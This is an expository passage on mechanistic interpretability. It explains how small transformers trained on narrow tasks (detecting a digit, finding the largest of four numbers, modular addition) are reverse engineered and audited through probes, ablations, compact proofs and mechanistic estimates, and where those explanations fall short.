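# Small networks trained on narrow synthetic tasks that have resisted full explanation

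## What it means to explain a small network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a fixed pattern of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The numbers it multiplies by are called parameters, or weights. A training program starts them at random values, runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of rounds the outputs are usually good, but the training program does not produce an explanation of how the network computes them.

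Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, try to supply that account afterwards, which they call reverse engineering. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Some of the most careful work concerns networks that are tiny by current standards, each trained on one task whose rules fit in a sentence, such as adding numbers in clock arithmetic, checking whether brackets match, or finding the second-largest number in a list. Even for these simple tasks, the explanations took years, needed revision, or left some of the computation unaccounted for. The unaccounted part is the remainder of an explanation, and its size matters to anyone who wants to rely on the network.

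### One input through a small transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design also used in current language models. For example, a transformer could be trained to read eight digits followed by an equals sign and answer "yes" if at least one digit is a 7 and "no" otherwise. For the input 3 0 7 1 9 9 2 4 =, the correct answer is "yes".

Each symbol is a token, and the network holds a table with one row of numbers per token, say 32 numbers. Looking up the row turns the token into a vector, its embedding. A second table supplies a vector for each position, which the network adds, so that the 9 in fifth place starts out slightly different from the 9 in sixth place. The result is nine vectors of 32 numbers each. Every later layer adds its output to these vectors, and the running sum at each position is the residual stream. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the remainder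 of an explanation.)

An attention head copies information from one position to another. It multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at the equals sign with the key at the third digit, for example, gives a score. The head scales the scores and applies a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides each result by the total, so that the weights over all positions up to the current one sum to 1. It then averages the value vectors with those weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, the output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the equals sign. If the third digit is a 7 and training has given 7 a key that matches the query, nearly all the weight falls on the third position, and the head adds a vector that marks a 7 at the equals sign. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can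 study where a head copies from separately from what it copies, because the query and key matrices determine the source and the value and output matrices determine the content.

Next comes the MLP layer (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position alone. It multiplies the 32 numbers up to a longer list, here 128, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the list back down to 32. The 128 entries are the layer's neurons. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Finally an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the equals sign into one raw score per possible answer, a logit for "yes" and a logit for "no", and the larger logit wins. Leaving out some rescaling that many transformers also do, and writing h₀ for the embedded input, the whole network is:

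h₁ = h₀ + Attention(h₀)

h₂ = h₁ + MLP(h₁)

logits = U · h₂, taken at the last position

Because the layers add their outputs, a logit is the sum of contributions that come straight from the embedding, through the attention head, and through the MLP layer. Much of the reverse engineering of small transformers starts from this sum. Some contributions are harder to analyze than others. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied transformers without MLP layers, and reported that they had had much less success in understanding MLP layers.

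### Every parameter in view, and no description

The invented network has 12,992 parameters, excluding constant terms. Anyone can print them all, compute any intermediate value exactly, and change any of them to see what happens. A biologist studying a cell doesn't have this kind of access. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats it as the odd feature of the field that researchers know all of a network's arithmetic and still do not understand the network.

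Knowing a network's task reveals little about how the network performs it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this point about language models, which are trained to predict the next word, but it also applies to the digit network. A head could single out 7s and copy a marker, as above. It could instead average all eight digits evenly, with the MLP layer detecting any trace of 7 in the result. The network could also combine these methods and memorise a few exceptions. All of these can reach the same low training error, so a correct description of the task is not enough to explain the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that an explanation may reproduce a network's outputs and still be unfaithful if its intermediate steps do not match the activations, which are the values the network computes on the way to its output.

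### The claim about auditing

A specialist model is trained for one task or one narrow domain, unlike a general-purpose model such as a chatbot. To audit a model is to examine whether it meets a stated requirement. The claim at issue is that a specialist model should be easy to audit because it is small, its task is clear, and anyone can check its answers.

Auditing can mean testing a model's behaviour, by running it and comparing its outputs with the right answers, or reading its internals to work out whether it uses the procedure the requirement calls for. An auditor can do both.

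Testing can fully establish the digit network's accuracy, because there are only 10⁸ possible inputs and a computer can run all of them. The same is true of any network whose inputs are few enough to list, but the number of inputs grows quickly with their length. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which allows about 17 million inputs. They chose four because it was the longest sequence for which they could feasibly check every case. A fifth number would multiply the count by 64.

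Past that point the auditor has to sample. If a million random tests produce no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly three in a million. That is reassuring if inputs in use are drawn the same way as the test inputs, but much less so if somebody chooses them deliberately or if one rare failure would do serious harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several weaknesses of behavioural testing. Some hardly affect a specialist of this kind, because a network that adds numbers is not going to recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Another applies fully: two models can agree on every tested input while one relies on a shortcut that fails on other inputs. The survey concludes that internal analysis is most needed for showing that a capability is absent, or for guarantees that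 must hold beyond the tested inputs, but warns that it is slow, expensive and often incomplete. Whether internal analysis can fill the gap for specialists depends on what counts as a successful analysis.

### Four standards of explanation

Researchers have accepted very different kinds of evidence for the statement "this is how the network does it". Four standards cover the cases.

The weakest form of explanation is decoding or fit, which shows that some fact can be read from the activations or that a formula matches them. For example, one might read the colour of every square on a game board from the activations of a network that has only seen lists of moves. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the fact from the activations. A linear probe multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant, so it can find only information that is encoded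 fairly directly. More complex probes are more accurate but provide weaker evidence, because the probe may be computing the fact itself. One safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better the real one does, a method Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang. Even if the real probe does much better, later layers may never use the information it found.

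Two scores recur with this standard. R-squared measures how well a formula fits a set of numbers. It is 1 minus the ratio of the formula's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average, so 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means the formula does no better than the average. An R-squared of 0.95 leaves 5% of the variation unexplained, and the score cannot show whether that 5% is harmless noise or part of how the network gets hard inputs right. F1 measures how well a detector finds the cases it should. It combines precision P (the share of its alarms that are correct) with recall R (the share of true cases it catches) as 2PR/(P + R). A detector with precision 0.9 and recall 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72. F1 is useful for rare facts. If something is true 1% of the time, a detector that never fires is 99% accurate but has an F1 of 0 because it catches nothing.

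Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for either score. Researchers look for better units with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that approximates an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalizes both reconstruction error and the use of too many features at once. A transcoder similarly uses a few active features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so researchers can put it in the layer's place and study the substitute. Both tools leave some error, and their features are not unique. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of its features reappear.

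A stronger test of an explanation is to intervene on the network. If the explanation is right, changing a particular part of the network should change the output in a predictable way. For example, removing the head that supposedly copies the largest number should leave the network unable to output it. In this kind of removal, called ablation, researchers replace a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measure how much performance drops. If performance collapses, the component was necessary, and ablating everything else tests whether it was sufficient. A finer test swaps in activations from a different input. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers write down a candidate algorithm and map each of its variables to a part of the activations. They then change a variable in the algorithm and the matching part in the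 network, and count how often the two outputs agree. The paper also notes that this count assumes different variables occupy separate parts of the activations, which may not be true in real networks.

This is much better evidence than a probe gives, but it can mislead in both directions. An ablation may do no damage because a second pathway does the same job. A flexible enough mapping can match an algorithm even to a network with random weights, according to work by Sutter and colleagues that the survey cites. A typical circuit (the subset of components said to produce a behaviour) also explains only 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues.

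A proved bound is a stricter standard. The explanation must yield a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number b, and checking the proof must take less computation than running every input. Without that limit, running every input would itself count as a proof, and its bound would be exact. A proof that accuracy is at least zero takes no computation but is uninformative, so a useful explanation has to give a higher bound while still taking less computation than the exhaustive check. For the largest-of-four networks, exhaustive checking took Gross and colleagues about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof built on part of their explanation guaranteed 95.31% with about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, however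 it was found, because more accurate explanations give tighter bounds and simpler ones give shorter proofs.

The last standard, the mechanistic estimate, does not require the guarantee. A researcher deduces the network's average performance from its weights and structure, without running samples, and the estimate passes if it is as close to the truth as sampling would be for the same amount of computing. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons from the weights alone, and beat sampling in some cases by a factor of over 100. Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and carries a summary of it through the network layer by layer. The summary consists of averages, then variances and covariances, then higher-order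 statistics that record how far the activations depart from a bell curve. Including more statistics improves the estimate but takes more computation.

The result is impressive, but the networks were untrained. Their random weights make their statistics well behaved. The proofs cover only wide networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. Training puts structure into weights, and somebody has to find that structure before an estimate can account for it.

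### An explanation that passes two tests and fails the third

Go back to the digit network, and suppose a researcher proposes this explanation: the attention head finds any 7 and copies a marker to the equals sign, the unembedding reads the marker, and the MLP layer does nothing that matters. (All the numbers here are made up.)

A linear probe on the residual stream at the equals sign, just after the head, detects whether a 7 is present with 99.9% accuracy, so the explanation passes the decoding test. The researcher then ablates the head, and the network answers "yes" to everything, which is right for 57% of random inputs. Replacing the MLP layer's output with its average does not change accuracy. The explanation predicts both results, so it also passes the intervention test, and most readers would probably accept it at this point.

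The researcher now tries to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. With the MLP layer held at its average, the head puts the right answer ahead by at least 4 logits on every input, and proving this takes little computation. In the real network, each of the layer's 128 neurons can push the logits towards the wrong answer by up to 0.05. On every input that anyone has run, these pushes mostly cancel and total less than 1. But the explanation doesn't include a reason for this, so the proof must allow for all 128 neurons pushing the wrong way at once. That would total 6.4, more than the head's guaranteed lead of 4. The proof therefore cannot certify any input, and the bound is zero, even though the network may well be right on every input.

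Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts of a network to whatever values hurt performance most, rather than to zero or their average. They had the same difficulty with real trained networks, where small unexplained terms from several components added up, in the worst case, to more than the explained part could offset. The researcher with the digit network could run all 10⁸ inputs, but then the explanation would no longer serve as a shortcut. The alternative is to work out what the 128 neurons do and prove that their effects cancel.

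A mechanistic estimate could make a less pessimistic assumption about the same unknowns: that the pushes are unrelated to one another and average out to zero. Their total is then typically no more than about 0.05 × √128, or 0.57, far below 4, so the estimated accuracy is close to 100%. But if training lined the neurons up on some rare pattern of digits, the estimate would miss the failure, whereas a valid proof could never have counted those inputs as correct.

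## Transformers that find the largest number

The networks that Gross and colleagues trained to output the largest of four numbers are simpler than the invented digit network because they have no MLP layer. The only component between the embedding and the unembedding is one attention head. Each network has 8,320 parameters and uses a vector with 32 entries for each position. At the position of the last number, it outputs 64 logits, one for each number from 0 to 63.

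Training took less than an hour on one processor and used 384,000 random sequences, about 2.3% of all possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks this way, each from a different random start, or seed. They worked out an explanation using one network and then checked whether it held for the other 150.

### Attend to the largest number, then copy it

The input can affect the logits by only two routes, through the attention head or along a direct path that takes the last number's vector straight to the unembedding. Each route is mostly a chain of matrix multiplications, so multiplying the matrices together shows what the chain does to every number.

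For the attention scores, this gives a table of 64 rows and 64 columns. Each row stands for a number in the last position, which supplies the query, and each column for a number the head might attend to, which supplies the key. In the trained networks, the table is very nearly a rank-one matrix, meaning one column of numbers multiplied by one row of numbers. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one patterns in order of size, gave a first pattern about 620 times larger than the second. This pattern is almost constant across queries, so the last number has little effect on where the head attends. The scores rise with the size of the key number, by an average of 1.236 for each step up. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, each number gets about 3.44 times the weight of the number just below it.

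A second table shows what the head adds to the logits when it attends to a given number. The largest entry is nearly always the one for that same number, on average 21.7 logits above the rest, so the head copies what it attends to. Copying breaks down for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four inputs are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences. Position hardly matters, since average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93% when Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention scores that depends on it.

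Take the input 12 40 37 39. With the average ratio of 3.44 per step, the head's weights are:

| Number | Steps below 40 | Size relative to 40 | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1 | 0.760 |
| 39 | 1 | 0.291 | 0.221 |
| 37 | 3 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| 12 | 28 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000 |

If copying a number raises its own logit by 21.7 relative to all others, then the logit for 40 exceeds the logit for 39 by (0.760 − 0.221) × 21.7, or 11.7. For the input 40 39 39 39, the lead is only 1.5 logits, because the single 40 gets a weight of 0.534 and the three 39s together get 0.466. Entries on the direct path are typically around 2.5, so a term considered negligible in the explanation could determine the answer for this input.

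A network with the average accuracy of 99.92% gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million possible inputs wrong. Only 2,401 inputs consist entirely of numbers below 7, so failed copying probably accounts for a minority of these errors. Near ties are an obvious candidate for the rest.

### Turning the explanation into a proof

This account does well on decoding and intervention. To get a proved lower bound on accuracy from it, Gross and colleagues split each proof into two parts. One is a program that computes a number from the weights of any network of this design. The other is a mathematical argument, written once for all weights, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The argument is short compared with the computation, so the length of the proof is in effect the number of operations the program performs.

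Proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy doesn't require understanding how the model works. Running the model on half the possible inputs can certify an accuracy of up to 50%, and running it on more inputs raises that bound in proportion.

The first improvement on this uses very little of the explanation. For a given largest number and last number, say 40 and 39, the smaller numbers in the other positions are called fillers. Because the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies, Gross and colleagues could prove that a mixture of fillers does no more harm than the worst input in which all the fillers are the same. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers. However long the list is, the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and 64³ is about 262,000. This is the proof that guarantees 95.31%.

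A program that runs in less than cubic time has to rely on more of the explanation. It can't check the largest number, the last number and the filler together, so it checks them two at a time and uses the worst case for the third. Attention rises steeply with the size of a number, so if every other number is at least a few steps below the largest, the head gives them very little weight. The program can then substitute the most harmful ones and still certify the answer. It counts inputs with a number closer to the largest as wrong, which excluded about 6.9% of sequences in the network that Gross and colleagues examined in most detail.

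Taking the worst case of each term separately also lowers the guaranteed accuracy. If two terms both depend on the last number, one may be smallest when that number is 3 and the other when it is 60, but no real input has both values. One remedy is to take the average part of one term, add it to the other, and take the worst case only over what remains. The guarantee was 70.2% with this trick and 34.9% without it.

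The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operations rounded to the nearest power of two.

| What the program does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Checks inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Considers the numbers two at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplifies the attention scores, multiplying out some of the leftover matrices | 2²² | 67.5% |
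| Simplifies the attention scores without multiplying out the leftover | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
| Treats the direct path in the same way as well | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

At this size, the last four programs need almost the same amount of compute. They differ in how the compute for each part grows with the size of the network, so the drop in the guarantee from 70% to 28% saves nothing meaningful here. It shows how a guarantee would weaken if a larger network made such savings necessary.

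Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the kind that takes less computation, and found that shorter proofs gave looser bounds. They also counted how many separate values each proof leaves for the program to look up. Running every input treats the network as a list of 2³⁰ values, 64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs. The proof with the 95.3% bound leaves about 2¹⁴, and those that take less computation leave 2¹² or 2¹³. The shorter proofs therefore rely on more of the explanation, even though their bounds are looser.

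That looks paradoxical if a better explanation should give a better bound. The paper argues that shortening a proof discards detail, and that a fair comparison holds the type of proof fixed. Networks whose attention table was closer to rank one, and so closer to the human account, tended to get higher bounds. The support is moderate. Even for the strategy with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound between networks.

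### When exhaustive testing stops being possible

These proofs aren't necessary for four numbers, because the model can be run on every possible input. Jason Gross, the paper's lead author, said this takes about a minute or a minute and a half (Filan, 2025, episode 40 of the podcast AXRP).

The team also trained 604 networks on longer lists, of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and reused the same proof strategies. Running every list of 20 is impractical, since it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. For these lists, the three-distinct-numbers proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% on average. It guaranteed 94.1% for lists of 5 and 91.4% for lists of 10.

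An auditor relying on the network could reasonably say that a proven minimum accuracy of 88.4% is not reassuring. Sampling put the true accuracy for lists of 20 at about 99.5%, while the proof leaves open that the network fails on more than one input in nine. But the proof covers every group of inputs with a separate bound, so an auditor can give more weight to the groups that matter most, or to those an adversary might choose, without a new proof. The bounds for those groups may be much lower than the average, though.

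### Leftover terms that a proof cannot ignore

Most of the lost accuracy in the proofs that take the least compute comes from small terms outside the explanation. The attention table is the product of four matrices: the embedding of the last number, the query matrix, the key matrix, and the embedding of the number attended to. To keep the proof short, the program should avoid multiplying them out. It can instead handle the one or two strongest patterns in each matrix exactly and bound the effect of the rest, which looks like noise, with entries that roughly follow a bell curve. Gross and colleagues call the resulting problem compounding structureless error.

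A made-up example shows how the errors compound. Suppose each of the four leftover matrices has entries of size 0.2 with random signs. Multiplying two of them makes each new entry a sum of 32 products of size 0.04. The signs mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about 0.04 × √32, or 0.23. If the signs are unknown, the only safe limit is 0.04 × 32, or 1.28. Multiplying by the third matrix gives a typical entry of 0.26 and a limit of 8.2, and multiplying by the fourth gives a typical entry of 0.29 and a limit of 52. The typical entry has barely grown, but the proof has to allow for entries about 180 times larger.

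The measured values follow a similar pattern. In the network studied most closely, the leftover could change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. One step between neighbouring numbers changes that difference by about 7, so the leftover is nearly harmless. The best limit Gross and colleagues could prove by multiplying out only some of the matrices was 5.67. Without multiplying out any, the limit was 97, or about 14 steps, so the proof had to allow for the head confusing 40 with 26. A cruder standard method gave 2,732, or about 390 steps, although the vocabulary spans only 63.

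The leftover matrices are also not quite "structureless". When the researchers replaced them with random numbers drawn from the same distribution, the largest difference was about 1.31, four standard deviations below the real 1.85, so an argument that assumed pure randomness would have underestimated it. The real errors were bigger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suspect that training tolerates this because the gap between the maximum and the runner-up is usually wider when the maximum is large.

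Filan asked why one wouldn't just multiply the matrices, since even in a big network that takes far less computation than running every input. Gross agreed, but said the shortcut no longer works once nonlinear steps sit between the matrices, because the program must then consider all the ways those steps could respond. He also said that essentially all of the work in these proofs goes into bounding error terms. The techniques for doing so carried over to later proofs about the MLP layer in modular addition and about networks that compose symmetries.

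The copying step leaves a different gap in the explanation. The network has to represent 64 different numbers in a vector of 32 entries, so the copying table cannot copy exactly, yet the correct number nearly always gets the highest value. Gross and colleagues found no computationally efficient way to bound this table without multiplying it out. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the network fits the copying into so few dimensions.

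As of March 2025, the problem of compounding errors was still open. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects to fine-tune networks (train them a little further) to suppress the leftover terms, but he gave no results. Suppression would work only for terms that do nothing useful, and in a larger network a term that is noise to one computation may be essential to another. Gross did not expect compact proofs about deployed language models unless developers changed the models to make proofs possible, which he thought might be worth doing where the stakes are extremely high.

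Filan suggested computing a random sample of the leftover entries and deriving a statistical bound from it, which would hold with high probability rather than with certainty. Gross liked the idea but had not worked it out. The 2026 estimates by Wu and colleagues avoid the worst case altogether, but they apply only to untrained networks.

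## The first account of a network that adds in modular arithmetic

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP layer, so Gross and colleagues could follow most of what happens in them by multiplying matrices. The best-known attempt to explain a small transformer that does have an MLP layer concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. With a modulus p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and if a + b is p or more, one subtracts p.

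Researchers took an interest in the task because networks learn it in an odd way. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported that networks trained on small tables of this kind could go from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen examples well after fitting their training examples. This late jump is called grokking. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) claimed to explain completely how one such network adds, and *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave the evidence in detail.

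### The network and its training

In the main experiment the modulus is 113. The network reads three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and at the equals sign it outputs 113 logits, one for each possible answer. It has a single layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 ReLU neurons, and its vectors have 128 entries. These dimensions give the number of parameters:

| Part | Size | Parameters |
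|---|---|---|
| Token embedding (113 numbers and the equals sign) | 114 × 128 | 14,592 |
| Position embedding | 3 × 128 | 384 |
| Attention (4 heads with 4 matrices each) | 16 × 128 × 32 | 65,536 |
| Into the neurons, with one constant per neuron | 128 × 512 + 512 | 66,048 |
| Out of the neurons, with one constant per vector entry | 512 × 128 + 128 | 65,664 |
| Unembedding | 128 × 113 | 14,464 |
| Total | | 226,688 |

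That is about 27 times the size of a largest-of-four network, although the task has far fewer inputs, only 113 × 113, or 12,769, pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. They used strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step unless the update from the training examples offsets it. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), when it rose to nearly 100%.

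### Addition as rotation

A network could in principle add by placing the numbers along a line, as a slide rule does, but it would then need an extra step to handle sums above 112. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a circle makes this step unnecessary. If a full turn corresponds to 113, each number is an angle, adding numbers means adding angles, and a sum above 112 wraps around to the correct angle automatically.

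The network uses several such circles at once, each with its own frequency k. At frequency k, moving from one number to the next increases the angle by k/113 of a full turn, or w = 2πk/113 radians. The proposed algorithm runs as follows for each frequency.

The embedding turns a into the two coordinates of its point on the circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.

The attention heads and the MLP layer then combine the two points into the point for the sum, using the school formulas for adding angles:

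cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The weights after the neurons compare this point with each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

Finally, the logit for c is a weighted sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over the frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, so the correct answer gets the highest logit.

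The second step is the hard one because it multiplies a term that depends on a by one that depends on b, and a matrix with fixed entries can only add. The third step doesn't need such a product, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c and the network can store them as weights. Nanda and colleagues named the procedure Fourier multiplication, after the mathematics of breaking a function into waves. Many later papers call it the "clock" algorithm, a name that *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits to Zhong and colleagues.

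Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, so that the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°. The number 3 sits at 154.3°, with coordinates (−0.901, 0.434), and 6 sits at 308.6°, with coordinates (0.623, −0.782). The first angle formula gives (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.223, and the second gives 0.975. These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9°, which is where 2 sits. Frequencies 2 and 3 work in the same way on their own circles. Adding the three cosines with equal weights gives:

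| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency alone would rank the candidates correctly, but by a smaller margin. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1, and its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.62.

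The wrong answers tie at −0.5 because 1, 2 and 3 are all the distinct frequencies for p = 7. For p = 113 there are 56, and the main network uses five of them, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which the paper calls its key frequencies. Frequency 14 alone barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from an answer that is off by 8, which scores 0.998. Frequency 35 gives that wrong answer −0.990, so adding the two frequencies brings its score close to 0, compared with 2 for the right answer. With all five at equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the closest wrong one, which is off by 16, scores about 2.6.

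### What the weights and activations show

To show that the network uses this algorithm, Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in its embedding table and logits. A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, and a table of random numbers would contain some of every frequency. The trained embedding table has sizeable components at only six frequencies, and later layers make little use of one of them. The logits, as functions of a and b, could contain thousands of different wave patterns, but only 20 have a significant size, and all of them belong to the other five frequencies, known as the key frequencies.

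The evidence is most direct for the last part of the network. Nanda and colleagues found that the route around the MLP layer contributes little, so the logits are approximately the 512 activations multiplied by a single matrix, the product of the MLP's output matrix and the unembedding. This matrix has 113 rows, so its rank could have been as high as 113. Yet a matrix of rank 10, built from one cosine and one sine wave in c for each key frequency, reproduces it to within 0.55% of its norm. This can be checked from the weights alone, without running the network on any input. It establishes the third step of the algorithm, provided that the neurons supply the right quantities as input to the matrix.

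Each of the ten patterns depends on one weighted sum of the neurons' activations. For the cosine at frequency 14, this sum is roughly 44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb). The two coefficients are nearly equal, as the angle formula requires. In each of the ten sums, a single term of the form cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

The same kind of test works on the final output. Over all pairs of inputs the network produces 113³ logits, about 1.4 million numbers, and the formula fits them with just five adjustable coefficients, one per key frequency. It explains 95% of their variance. When Nanda and colleagues put the formula's values in place of the real logits, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. (The loss is the average of −log of the probability assigned to the right answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives 4.73, so both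 values are tiny.)

This improvement suggests that the missing 5% is noise that hurts the network's performance. But it is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it looks, because a sum of these cosines with positive coefficients always peaks at the right answer. The substitute was therefore almost certain to work, however the real network computed its logits.

Interventions inside the network are more informative. Keeping only the ten sums that the output matrix uses from the neurons' activations halved the loss to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also clearly hurt performance, but removing any one of the other 51 did not.

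### Heads and neurons one at a time

The account is less tidy for individual components. Each of the four heads splits its attention between a and b in a pattern that follows a wave of one frequency, and a simple formula explains 98 to 99% of the variation. The amount of attention and the content that a head copies both depend on the numbers, so a head can multiply the two. Two of the heads do this, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two follow opposite patterns that nearly cancel, so together they pass on waves at all five key frequencies without multiplying them. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this second pair serves to amplify the embedding, which weight decay keeps small. If this is right, the products needed at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must come from the MLP layer.

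Each neuron applies ReLU to a weighted sum, so it does not multiply its inputs either. Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's activation, as a function of a and b, with a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, which can include products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb). For 433 of the 512 neurons, the polynomial explains more than 85% of the variance. These neurons also contribute to the logits almost entirely at their own frequency. For instance, the 44 neurons of frequency 14 contribute almost only waves of that frequency.

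The remaining 79 neurons, 15% of the layer, fit badly. When the researchers replaced the other 433 with their polynomials, the loss rose by only 3%, but they left the 79 unchanged, so this didn't test them. A stricter test restricted every neuron to its cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) terms at the key frequencies, and the loss fell by 77%. The network can therefore add without anything else the badly fitting neurons do. Why they behave as they do is still unexplained, and even a neuron that passes the 85% threshold may have up to 15% of its variation unaccounted for.

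Four more runs from different random starts gave similar results. Each settled on three or four frequencies, mostly different ones, and the single-wave fits explained between 93 and 99% of the variance. The fit to the logits varied more when the researchers changed the training set-up. The formula explained 99.0% of the variance in the logits for a network trained on 70% of the pairs, but only 63.9% for one trained on 80%, which had two key frequencies. For networks trained with a light form of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, the figure was 71 to 74%, and the researchers suggest that these networks are worse at the task. That can't explain the 63.9%, because that network got more than 99.95% of test pairs right. Nanda and colleagues count all of these networks as using variations of Fourier multiplication, which may be true, but the formula leaves more than a third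 of the variation in that network's output unexplained.

### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could track two new measurements over the course of training. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies from the logits, so it rises as the network relies more on the algorithm. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the terms that the algorithm uses, so it falls once those terms are enough to produce good answers. During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized its training pairs, and the key frequencies played no part. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, which the paper calls circuit formation, training and test loss both stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was gradually shifting from memorized answers to the algorithm. Between epochs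 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the remaining memorization, and test loss dropped suddenly only in this cleanup phase.

The middle phase is the most interesting for an auditor, because the network's internals were changing steadily for 8,000 epochs while tests of its behaviour would have shown no progress. However, the researchers tracked these changes using key frequencies that they found in the finished network and then applied to its earlier versions. They say they can't predict when the jump will come.

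Why grokking happens is also less clear than how it unfolds. In these experiments it needed weight decay or dropout, and a training set of the right size. The network generalized at once when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, and had not generalized after 40,000 epochs when trained on 20% or less. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) likewise found that grokking occurs only in a narrow range of weight decay. The delay between fitting the training pairs and generalizing also varied, from 30,000 to 76,000 steps across five transformers that differed only in their random start. *Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that measurements like excluded loss track grokking without explaining it. In its analysis, weight decay evens out the spacing of the embeddings, but this isn't enough, because the choice of training pairs sets an upper limit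 on test accuracy.

### How much "fully" covers

In the 2023 abstract, Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks". In the conference version of the abstract, they go further and present the result as showing that one can fully reverse engineer trained networks. The first claim is easier to defend, because one can identify the steps of an algorithm without accounting for every neuron that carries them out.

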